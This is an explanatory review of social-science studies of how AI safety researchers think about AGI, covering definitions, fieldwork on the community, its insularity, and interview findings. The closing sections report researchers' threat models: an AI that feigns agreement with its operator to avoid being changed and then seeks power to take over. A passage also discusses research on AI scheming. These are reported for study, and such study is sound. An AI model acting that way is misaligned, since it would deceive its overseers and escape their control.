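# Interview and ethnographic studies of how AI safety researchers picture artificial general intelligence

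## What do these studies examine, and which concepts do they use?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and what would count as AGI, yet many already plan around it. Since about 2022, a small number of social scientists and some members of the AI safety community have studied what AI researchers expect by interviewing them, observing their forums and meetings, and analysing their texts. Few such studies exist, and attitudes within the field may be one reason. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) examined how experts in AI safety and AI ethics regard interviews, surveys, fieldwork and similar methods, and found that technical researchers were more likely to undervalue them. It attributed such differences largely to conflicting standards of knowledge and low familiarity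 with the methods.

### AGI and the people who prepare for it

The definition of AGI is disputed. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, the social researcher Shazeda Ahmed points to competing definitions and gives OpenAI's as an example. By her account, its head, Sam Altman, repeatedly describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at every economically valuable task. Jõemaa's *Alignment and safety challenges in a superintelligent AI landscape*, a master's thesis built on five interviews with members of online alignment communities, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording, which defines AGI as common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. Bostrom's definition doesn't refer to economic value, so a system could meet it and still be too slow or too expensive to take anyone's job.

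Some interviewers avoid the term "artificial general intelligence". McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked about "human-level AI". Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked about AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", a narrower concept that doesn't cover abilities in fields such as medicine or law. The choice of term affects the dates people give. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists public predictions that run from 2026–2027 (Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic) to 2040–2050 or later (Yann LeCun, then at Meta), and attributes the spread partly to the lack of an agreed definition. That is plausible, but remarks from different interviews cannot show how much of the spread comes from differing definitions and how much from disagreement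 about the technology.

AI safety is just as hard to define. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the name should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including harm from biased hiring software and breaches of privacy. They also show that people in the field often speak and act as though it meant work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Work on present harms is largely called AI ethics and has its own conferences. The studies in this literature mostly use "AI safety" in the narrower sense, to refer to the researchers, funders and organisations that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Much of these groups' technical work concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend.

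Many of these people came to the subject through effective altruism. Ahmed says that graduate students in philosophy at Oxford and Cambridge founded this movement to work out how to do the most good. An early idea was "earning to give", which meant taking the best-paid job available and donating 10 per cent of the income, later more. Many effective altruists also adopted longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future deserves great weight. This led them to study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run prospects.

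The rationalist movement overlaps with effective altruism but began separately, in online writing about how to reason more accurately. Its main forum is LessWrong. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of how discussion of AI risk has evolved, 56.5 per cent of the site's members work in computing and 63.9 per cent accept consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. Moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, and readers vote posts up or down. Much AI safety research first appears there or on similar sites, without peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes this as a separate intellectual ecosystem that left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

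A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Field and colleagues restrict the term to xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety researchers work both inside and outside these companies, so people who warn about AGI sometimes work with those building it and occasionally build it themselves.

### Four concepts from the social study of science

In *Epistemic Cultures*, Knorr Cetina (1999) defines an epistemic culture as the arrangements and mechanisms that, in a given field, "make up how we know what we know". She compared high-energy physicists at CERN with a group of molecular biologists in Germany, observing, rather than assuming, how each field produces knowledge. The corresponding question for AI safety is what settles an argument. It might be an experiment on a current model, a forecaster's track record, a thought experiment, or a forum post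 that nobody can rebut.

An epistemic community is a group of people, while an epistemic culture is a set of practices. The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the first term in the study of international policy, where he used it for networks of professionals whose recognised expertise gives them influence over decisions. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) takes a looser definition from later work, in which an epistemic community is one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Critics dispute whether anyone can have expertise about a technology that does not yet exist, but a community can meet the looser definition without that dispute being settled.

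Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept of the sociotechnical imaginary to compare how nations think about science. A sociotechnical imaginary is a vision of a desirable future, attainable through science and technology, that people hold collectively, institutions stabilise and someone performs in public. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) extends the concept to AI companies. It treats an imaginary as a judgement about how people ought to live, not just a forecast. An imaginary also needs an institution behind it, so a chief executive's essay about AGI can express one but an anonymous blogger's identical claim cannot. Once an imaginary is established, people see one possible future as the only one. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the concept to AI risk, including a text that predicts human extinction. The word "desirable" fits that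 text awkwardly, but it can still apply if the desirable future is the one in which governments halt or tightly restrict AI development in time.

The sociology of expectations looks more narrowly at particular claims. Its standard references are Harro van Lente's 1993 work and a 2006 paper by Mads Borup and colleagues. Its central idea, as Barkett summarises it, is that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Sociologists can study this effect without deciding whether a claim is correct, because both true and false forecasts can influence investment and careers.

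Van Lente's particular interest was how a promise becomes a requirement. With AGI as the illustration, the steps run like this.

1. Someone with standing says that a technology is achievable. Field and colleagues give an example: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has named automating scientific discovery as one of the company's main priorities, with a plan to build automated AI researchers.
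2. Other people act on the claim before anyone can check it. Investors put in money, students choose the topic, and conferences make room for it. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, scheduled a 2026 workshop on AI that improves itself.
3. The general promise turns into a list of tasks. If automated researchers are on the way, somebody has to measure how well AI systems do research, and several teams have built tests for this. A topic that was once optional now looks like a gap.
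4. The tasks become obligations. Funders want returns, and each lab assumes that its rivals are pressing ahead. A researcher who privately doubts the promise must still deliver the milestone, because her budget and her colleagues' plans depend on it. Oldenburg and Papyshev report a similar pattern from a study of national AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany, whose authors called it "lock-in": investments require returns, and promises demand fulfilment.
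5. People cite progress on the milestones as evidence for the original claim, which attracts more money and more people.

The examples fit the steps without proving that one caused the next. Workshops and tests might have appeared anyway, because the systems had improved.

A warning can influence research in the same way as a promise. Suppose a safety funder accepts that AGI is five years away. An applicant whose method needs ten years of groundwork then has to explain how it could be useful in time, whatever date she herself expects. But she may instead have chosen her problem because it looked solvable or because her supervisor works on it, so an observer who wants to show that expectations influenced her choice has to rule out those explanations.

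### What each method can observe

If a researcher at a frontier lab says that AGI is five years away, the field calls this her *timeline*. Her account of how AI could cause a catastrophe is her *threat model*, and her account of how her work would improve the outcome is the work's *theory of change*. Four methods would each capture a different part of her views.

In a survey, a researcher picks an answer from a list or enters a year or a probability. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. With that many replies, an analyst can see whether a researcher's five-year forecast is typical or extreme, and can compare the results with those from a very similar 2022 questionnaire. But the analyst has only a number from her, and if the questionnaire defines AGI differently than she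 does, that number isn't about AGI as she understands it.

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer has a list of topics but can ask follow-up questions, so researchers can explain their answers. A researcher who expects AGI in five years might explain that her forecast assumes continued growth in computing power, or that by AGI she means a system that could do her own job. McLean's 17 interviews with AI safety experts covered what would happen, how it might go wrong, which research would reduce the risk most and whether that research could backfire. McLean also asked people to answer from their own model of the world and to avoid deferring to others. Without that instruction, a researcher might simply repeat her colleagues' forecast.

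The interviews by Field and colleagues lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers defined key terms when they first came up, which made the answers easier to compare. The first author then read the transcripts and labelled passages by theme, which social scientists call qualitative coding. The team also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions on some questions into categories. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or through snowball sampling, in which early participants recommend later ones. In two previous interview studies of AI research automation, Owen interviewed eight people and Leibowich and colleagues interviewed five.

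Counts from such interviews do not mean the same thing as survey results. McLean's questions changed as the interviews went on. In *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, one of the posts that report the results, McLean warns that when some respondents held a view, the rest of the 17 did not necessarily reject it.

An ethnographer can compare what researchers say about artificial general intelligence with what they do. If a researcher says it is five years away, the ethnographer can watch whether she starts a project that needs seven, whether she gives the same figure to a journalist as to her team, and what happens in a meeting when a new colleague says thirty. This requires a long stay in one place, like the anthropologist Diana Forsythe's in AI laboratories decades ago. Ahmed and colleagues, who by Ahmed's account began their research in 2022, examined four sites: online forums and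 career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls their study an ethnography. Conduct and text are hard to separate on a forum because a post is both. An observer there can see whose arguments win votes, but not who stayed silent in the office. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, announced a second project by the group, then in progress, on the daily work practices of people in alignment.

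Discourse analysis examines what researchers publish. In a researcher's essay, for example, the analyst looks at whether AGI is described as something that "arrives" by itself or something that named companies decide to build, and which futures are never mentioned. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked four sets of questions about each of their texts: what future it wants, who wins and loses, what role science plays, and how much room remains for human choice. Barkett compared one essay by Altman with one by Amodei. This method shows how a text presents the future. It cannot show whether the author believes it or, as Barkett explicitly says, whether readers are persuaded.

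Other researchers analyse thousands of texts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used software and qualitative coding to analyse the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers from AI safety and AI ethics. They left out blog posts, so our researcher's essay would not appear. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) did draw on such writing, collecting 28,259 shorter pieces from LessWrong along with books, newsletter summaries and transcripts of lectures and interviews.

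The four records of this researcher may not agree. She might predict in the survey that AGI is five years away, tell an interviewer that this date holds only if investment continues, begin a seven-year project, and publish an essay that presents AGI as certain to arrive. She need not be lying in any of them, since each was produced for a different audience. A study that has only one of these records shouldn't be treated as evidence of what the others would show.

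### The main studies

The table lists the studies introduced above whose sample and dates are known. For studies of texts, the dates refer to the texts or to their collection.

| Study and base | Who or what | Method | Sample | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Researchers published at leading AI venues | Survey | 2,778 people | Autumn 2023 |
| McLean, published by FAR.AI | AI safety experts | Semi-structured interviews | 17 people | March 2023 – February 2024 |
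| Field and colleagues, MATS (a training programme in AI safety) | AI researchers, 11 of them current or former frontier lab staff | Semi-structured interviews | 25 people, of 182 invited | August – September 2025 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, Princeton | The AI safety community | Ethnography and analysis of texts | 4 sites | Begun in 2022 |
| *Understanding AI alignment research* | Alignment research and forum posts | Computational text analysis | 28,259 LessWrong pieces, plus other texts | Up to 2022 |
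| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, Carnegie Mellon | AI safety and AI ethics papers | Text mining and qualitative coding | 3,550 papers | Retrieved up to 9 July 2025 |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev, Copenhagen and Lingnan | Manifesto-style texts on AI | Discourse analysis | 3 texts | 2022 – 2025 |
| Barkett, Columbia | Essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | Discourse analysis | 2 essays | September – October 2024 |

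## What has fieldwork among AI safety researchers found?

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe showed that an observer in an AI laboratory can notice things that an interviewer would miss. In the 1980s and 1990s she worked among people who built expert systems, programs that imitate a human specialist by applying a large set of rules. When she asked the engineers what their work involved, they talked about solving problems and writing code, but she saw that they also spent much of their time on meetings, email, supervising students and looking after the machines. They left these tasks out because they didn't regard most of them as real work.

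Shazeda Ahmed has applied Forsythe's approach to AI safety. In the podcast discussion *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she told Hendrix (2024) that she was still trying to answer Forsythe's question of what people are doing when they say they are doing AI. Her study with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, is the main published fieldwork on the subject. Later writers already treat it as a standard description. For instance, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it on the culture behind much current research and policymaking.

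### How Ahmed and colleagues approached the community

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed kept meeting people interested in AGI and existential risk at academic and industry events. They seemed to her a close-knit group outside the mainstream. Then in 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made him a billionaire, gave large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed wanted to see how the money would affect a small group that already had members in influential places, and the team began by looking at whom the fund supported. FTX went bankrupt later that year and the fund dissolved, but the community kept growing.

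The team asked how the community develops and maintains itself through social, intellectual and organisational practices. According to Ahmed, much of the material was public: forum posts, job boards and records of who received grants. Forsythe, by contrast, spent years in the laboratory. The team chose not to explore parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so the study cannot show which of the habits it describes are unique to AI safety. Some, such as having a shared reading list and funders who know their grantees, are also found in many academic fields.

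The article appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. The issue had an unusual review process in which contributors reviewed each other's papers, one of its editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix. Her co-editor Jacob Metcalf said that reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative about a community, or too general about people, and that the editors wanted to push back. He insists that the papers are empirical. Still, reviewers should check whether claims about a whole community generalise too far, and contributors who shared the issue's critical outlook may have been less likely to do so.

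The notes to the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe AI safety as a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency, much of which is rooted in American hostility to China. Ahmed told Hendrix that policymakers who give in to this "manufactured urgency" have less time for problems with testable solutions. Yet she also describes most of her interviewees as very earnest, which suggests that she is not simply hostile to them.

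### Web forums and career advice

Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that surpass human intelligence, and follows online debates about AI and the future of humanity. She decides to work on the risks of AI, takes a job building large language models at a technology company, and reads forum papers about safety in her spare time. Ahmed and colleagues say this roughly matches a real path. She gets her friends, her reading and her reasons for taking the job from the same community.

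Ahmed says in the Overthink interview that the real entrants had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read a small canon that also included Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and the books of William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's leading philosophers. The career organisation 80,000 Hours could then direct them towards particular jobs. It judged problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and AI safety scored well on neglectedness because few people worked on it. Its job board let visitors search by problem, so people worried about AI could find posts at companies that build it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as in the British government.

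Ahmed objects that AI safety is no longer neglected, given how much money has gone into it. Under the framework, that should lower its ranking unless its estimated importance has risen in the meantime, as people who now expect AGI sooner would say it has.

Recruitment became a job of its own, which the field calls field-building. The forum post *Now What* somewhat ironically calls the reasoning behind it effective altruism's "classic pyramid scheme argument", in which anyone who recruits two people like herself doubles her impact. The doubling assumes that she gives up her own research to recruit. The post points out that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research. Entry-level programmes no longer lack applicants. According to Transformer, applications to the MATS training programme have grown about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now close to Harvard's.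 The people who choose among those applicants have considerable influence over who becomes an AI safety researcher.

The field's forums also filter ideas. On LessWrong, *From paperclips to bombs* explains, users with a stronger record on the site have stronger votes. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, requires "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A newcomer with an unpopular argument therefore has to convince people whose standing rests partly on the arguments she disputes. She may also get a better hearing than elsewhere, since Transformer, which is critical of the field, says that both sites host detailed, good-faith discussion rarely seen in traditional venues.

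When Ahmed presented the work at Princeton, Molly Crockett asked whether this community discloses its interests, as researchers with tobacco money have to. Ahmed replied, as she later told Hendrix, that she and some of her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other to omit or play down a project's connection with effective altruism. She gives no count. Other participants are open about such links, and Transformer discloses in its article on insularity that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, belongs to the network under discussion.

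### AI forecasting

Forecasting turns hunches about the future into numbers that people can compare and later score, and it gives accurate forecasters authority. *Open Thread 419*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Peter Wildeford came first of 2,975 participants in a forecasting contest. Wildeford is a leader at Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist organisation, and at an institute for AI policy. The blogger says that he often relies on Wildeford's blog for his own opinions on geopolitics, and that the contest results suggest readers should too.

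That is reasonable advice for geopolitics, but trusting a contest winner on AGI would be a bigger step. The organisers of an annual contest can check the answers after a year, and somebody who does well repeatedly, as Wildeford has, is unlikely to have been merely lucky. Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035. A good record suggests that the forecaster is careful with probabilities, but it comes from questions about familiar kinds of events.

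Ahmed is interested in what happens when the predicted dates arrive. In 2024 she told the hosts of Overthink that some members of the community expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years, and she wondered whether they'd find a new excuse if neither happened. Those dates fall between 2027 and 2029, so her question is still open. If the forecasts turn out roughly right, the critics who called them hype should also have to explain why they were wrong.

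Members also argue about who should be allowed to do the forecasting. In *casebash's Shortform*, the forum user casebash says forecasting organisations should be more careful about whom they hire, after three people left one for work that casebash thinks speeds up AI development. The departures give a funder who cares about existential risk less reason to support that organisation, however good its work. Choosing staff partly for their concern about AI makes sense for such a funder, but it is a drawback for readers of the forecasts, since the team may also share assumptions about how soon there will be cause for concern.

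### Research papers

The people Ahmed studied describe alignment as a process of finding out what people value, encoding those values in an AI system, and testing whether the system keeps to them in many different circumstances. Researchers quickly build on each other's forum posts. In a separate interview study, Ahmed's team asked researchers what they do each day and how they know they are getting closer. Ahmed thinks loose definitions make it hard to point to any measurable sign that a system has become safer.

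Alignment research often produces a modest technical fix. Ahmed's example is watermarking, which marks a language model's output so that a reader can later establish that a machine wrote it. She considers this valuable, but asks why such limited, ordinary work on a company's product needs a heroic story about saving the future. The engineers Forsythe studied left the dull parts out when they described their job, while the alignment researchers in Ahmed's account say that their ordinary engineering serves a much larger purpose. Her evidence doesn't show that they are mistaken about this purpose. A large problem could require many small fixes, and someone who believes this would describe the work in the terms she finds inflated.

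Some people who take the field's money don't believe in its purpose. The Future Fund sometimes paid to free a computer science professor from teaching for a term, and Ahmed told Hendrix that such professors regarded the money as just another grant. It troubles her that they didn't look into the ideas behind it. This also means that a paper can count as AI safety research even if its author has never thought about longtermism, so it is hard to tell from a list of papers or grants who belongs to the community.

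### Prize competitions

In a prize competition, a sponsor poses a question and offers money for the best answers. Anyone may enter, including people with no degree or contacts, and the winners gain cash and some standing in the community. FLF's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* announces a recent example on the Effective Altruism Forum. The sponsor has set aside about $200,000 for entries that help make it possible to trace where knowledge comes from and how it has been assessed, which it thinks recent AI advances have made newly practical. The competition isn't about AGI as such, but it reached the same audience in the same way.

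According to the announcement, the size of each award will reflect "how much an entry moves us". Events decide who was right in a forecasting contest, but here the judges measure how much their own minds changed, which depends on what they already believed. An argument they already accept cannot move them much, and neither can one that starts from premises they reject. This is a sensible way for the sponsor to pay for useful ideas it hadn't considered. It is a weaker way to find out whether the sponsor's whole approach is wrong, because the person best placed to say so may share too few premises with the judges to win, or may not bother to enter.

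### Do these people form one epistemic community?

Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups have merged into a single epistemic community, which by their definition must share values as well as methods.

There is good evidence of overlap in people, money and meeting places. A leading forecaster also leads policy organisations, and a sponsor recruits for its prize on the forum that job seekers and funders already read. Transformer reports a longer series of connections through METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it has hired former staff of 80,000 Hours and of two funders with roots in effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which was founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center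 for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

Some of this overlap was to be expected because the team started from one fund's grantees, who have a funder in common. The team would have needed a second starting point, such as people who publish safety papers at machine learning conferences, to see how many people work on the same problems outside the network.

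The evidence for shared values is weaker, and some of Ahmed's own findings count against them. Not all of her interviewees identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. She has repeatedly met people in effective altruist clothing who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. She says members are very divided on regulation, and some want to stop AI development altogether until proper safeguards exist. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these circles before becoming one of their harshest critics, told Hendrix about contacts at DeepMind who work on specific problems and reject the worldview that Torres believes gave rise to the company.

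Ahmed could answer this with the work of Mollie Gleiberman, which she recommends. Gleiberman distinguishes a public effective altruism, concerned with causes that most people find reasonable, such as animal welfare and pandemic prevention, from a core with more contestable beliefs about AI and the far future. People could then join for the public causes without sharing the core's values, and the core would still set the direction. This may well be true, but it makes the claim of a single community very hard to refute, because agreement counts as evidence of the core and any dissenters can be placed outside it. To test the claim, a researcher would have to name the core members first and then check whether they decide which projects get money and attention.

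The evidence that AI safety researchers form a network with shared funders, forums and employers is much stronger than the evidence that they share a creed. Ahmed has since moved towards the claim of a shared creed. Ahmed's 2025 talk at the University of California, Santa Cruz, listed in Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), had "epistemic monoculture" in its subtitle. A monoculture would have to exclude rival ideas as well as favour its own, so the people who wear effective altruist T-shirts but reject effective altruist ideas are some evidence against that thesis.

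### How insular is the field?

An article in Transformer, based mostly on interviews with people in and around the field, argues that a network can have diverse beliefs and still pay too little attention to outsiders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on the transition to highly capable AI. Funders and researchers live and work in a few places, chiefly London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and some are housemates or couples, though the article acknowledges that academics also tend to date each other. The concern is that a small group with the same friends and donors can mistake its own agreement for evidence.

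Two examples lend this worry some support. The first is from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out from a neural network's internal activity how it produces its answers. Specialists in natural language processing, an older field, complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the mainstream literature and venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. The second example is research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. A paper quoted in Transformer compares this research with the attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when researchers saw what they hoped to see. Most of the papers that claim to find scheming were written by a small, overlapping group of people already convinced that AGI may be near. The paper warns of groupthink, but it treats the risk of scheming as serious and calls for better evidence.

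In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University checked ten alignment papers for five practices. Four papers reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met his standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their remaining risks or limitations in some detail, though Navaie says he deliberately set a low bar for this.

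The 95 per cent confidence interval for the result of none in ten extends to 27.8 per cent, and Navaie concludes from this that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. That conclusion is a little too strong. He did all the classification himself, on a pilot sample that he plans to expand to at least 30 papers with a second person checking. A new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to attempt, so the measure would miss any checks made later. The pilot also has no comparison group. If ten ordinary machine learning papers also scored zero, the finding would apply to machine learning generally and would not show that AI safety is especially insular.

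Members of the community reply first that peer review is too slow for them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that to someone who expects AGI to take off within two years, writing papers looks like standing around. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, adds that people in machine learning have usually seen the important papers on Twitter before the conference. Gleave's point is strong, because machine learning researchers of every kind now publish before review, and review itself has deteriorated so far that ICML had to condemn reviewers who hand the job to ChatGPT.

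Speed is only part of the explanation. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal who also works on safety, listed the reasons researchers outside academia gave him for avoiding machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first reason is close to a definition of insularity, and only being too busy has to do with time.

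The independent researcher Alex Altair offers a franker defence. When he recruited for his team, he had to vet strangers, while with people he knew it was "just so much easier". Any small organisation would recognise this, but hiring acquaintances also keeps a network closed, even when nobody intends to exclude outsiders. Screening forecasters by their aims, as casebash proposes, would strengthen the effect.

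Academia may be reducing some of the separation. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as very fringe. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares that old suspicion to how people feel about a religious recruiter, but she now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. That interest will lead more professors to supervise and examine work in the field, and some of them may start by pointing out which of its methods already existed.

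### Smaller and unfinished fieldwork

Ahmed's interviews with alignment researchers could test her broader claims, but the findings were still preliminary when she gave the Santa Cruz talk in May 2025. She has also begun fieldwork on the utopian and dystopian visions of AI engineers in the United States, according to the Luma notice for a later talk, *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*. The notice doesn't include any results.

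Spencer Kaplan's dissertation, an ethnography of machine learning researchers in the Bay Area, is closer to Forsythe's work than forum-based studies are. It is unfinished, so for now it is better evidence that such fieldwork is under way than of what AI researchers believe. The 2023 "Seeker's Game" vignettes are slighter, since they rest on fewer than ten formal interviews. They can help readers understand an unfamiliar attitude, but they can't show how many people share it.

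Jasmine Sun, a journalist, calls her 2026 reporting on the AI industry an "anthropology of disruption". She has spent time in San Francisco's AI subcultures, and a summary by Qureshi on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the motives she found among the people who build frontier AI. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, and some believe the technology will come whatever anyone does. Others fear ending up in a "permanent underclass" or think they are building humanity's worthy successor. This variety counts against the idea that a single ideology drives the industry. But Sun covers the whole industry, of which safety researchers are only a part, and reporters look for people with something striking to say. Her reporting therefore shows that each motive exists, but not how common it is.

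Nobody appears to have published a sustained, independent ethnography from inside a frontier lab. Outsiders learn about daily life there mainly from staff, former staff and journalists. One former OpenAI employee, who asked Transformer for anonymity, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said that this affected which projects people were willing to take on. If a company gave an ethnographer access and permission to publish, she could track how drafts changed during review and might also learn which projects researchers dropped before that stage.

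## What do AI safety researchers say about AGI when interviewed?

Interviewers have reached frontier lab staff more easily than ethnographers have. Of the 17 people Euan McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, five worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI. The others included three at universities, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, several researchers at non-profits, and Holly Elmore, who ran the American branch of the Pause AI movement. McLean wanted to know what such people believe about the overall course of AI because he thought many of their opinions existed only in their heads and in lunchtime conversations.

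McLean looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, some seniority, and contact details that were easy to find. All the respondents already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. He also approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old and influential safety organisation, but nobody there was available. FAR.AI funded the study and employs McLean, and two respondents also worked there. Although the interviews began in March 2023, 12 of the 17 took place in January and February 2024, so the study mostly reflects opinion in those two months. FAR.AI published *Big Picture AI Safety* in May 2024.

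There were five main questions.

1. What will the first human-level AI look like, and when will it arrive?
2. Could AI cause an existential catastrophe? If so, how, and with what probability?
3. Suppose the AI safety community prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. What did it do?
4. Which research direction or other activity would reduce the risk most, and could it backfire?
5. What big mistakes has the community made?

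Four respondents thought that people in the field too readily adopt the views of a few leaders, such as Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. McLean had tried to counter this by telling everyone to answer from their own model of the world. One of the 17 respondents, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it. If he is right, the instruction will have helped people avoid only the deference they were aware of.

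### What will the first human-level AI look like?

McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly 100 per cent of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Respondents often called this a bad definition and answered a question they preferred, so the counts combine answers to slightly different questions.

Seven interviewees expected AGI not to be radically different from GPT-4 and the other large language models of the time. They thought it would need better training, some changes to its architecture, and "scaffolding", software around the model that helps it make and carry out plans. Two of the seven also thought that researchers should concentrate on language models, regardless of how likely these are to reach human level, because nobody can run experiments on a system that hasn't been invented.

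Four people leaned towards something quite different. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that developers might run out of training data first and then need a system that learns more efficiently. Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, thought a general system might have to reason in ways that words don't capture, as people do when they picture something or follow an intuition. Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, remembered that many people had once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because it was the exciting breakthrough at the time. He thought they might now be making the same mistake with language models. His argument is a reason to be less confident in any forecast based on the latest success, but it isn't evidence for any particular alternative.

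The two groups' views were closer than they appear from the numbers. Of the four people who discussed whether human-level AI would be a neural network, three thought it most likely would. The fourth, David Krueger, put the chance that developers will build it mainly from deep learning at 60 to 80 per cent. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about how much still has to be invented.

Four respondents thought a "hard takeoff" likely, and one thought it unlikely. In a hard takeoff, AI systems learn to do AI research, and progress then speeds up so much that superintelligence follows within months, days or even hours. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Krueger all stressed the moment when AI can do this research, but they disagreed about what would follow. Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from disruptive but familiar AI to out-of-control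 superhuman systems in less than a month. Cotra expected the transition to take several months to a couple of years, which might give a government time to pass a law.

Human-level AI may not arrive as a single event. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, said that AI was very good at short tasks and became steadily worse at longer ones. He expected that by the time a system could work on its own for a month, it would already have published theoretical physics papers. Greenblatt thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that the first systems to automate most human labour would be much stupider than people in some ways and much cleverer in others. A researcher who expects such uneven progress can give very different dates for human-level AI depending on which ability she has in mind.

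McLean collected dates but offered them mainly as background and pointed readers to larger forecasts. In April 2024 the median forecast was 2047 in the AI Impacts survey, 2031 on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2032 on the prediction market Manifold. Filan thought that human-level AI was possible within ten years and that it would be strange if it took more than a hundred. He doubted that exact numbers would add much.

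### How could it cause a catastrophe?

Most respondents used Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which does not require everyone to die. The most common threat model in *Big Picture AI Safety* was takeover by a misaligned AI. Seven people accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it.

In the usual version, someone builds a system that is very good at getting things done but whose goals differ from its operator's. It may pretend to share the operator's goals so that nobody changes it. The system then tries to take control of the world, because power is useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this reasoning instrumental convergence. To answer the objection that a program could not do so much, Gleave asked McLean to imagine a thousand cheap copies of an AI no cleverer than himself, working constantly, and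 noted that the team behind the Stuxnet computer worm probably had no more than 100 members.

Alex Turner of Google DeepMind thought that recent AI had undermined the story's assumptions. Earlier writers had worried about an AI that would follow instructions too literally, but a user can now briefly describe a small program to a language model and usually get what they wanted. Turner thought an AI might still take over if a person told it to, and gave North Korea as an example of who might do so. His evidence is good against the worry about literal-mindedness, but it is less relevant to an AI that understands its instructions perfectly and only pretends to accept them. Hubinger regarded such deception as the main danger to test for.

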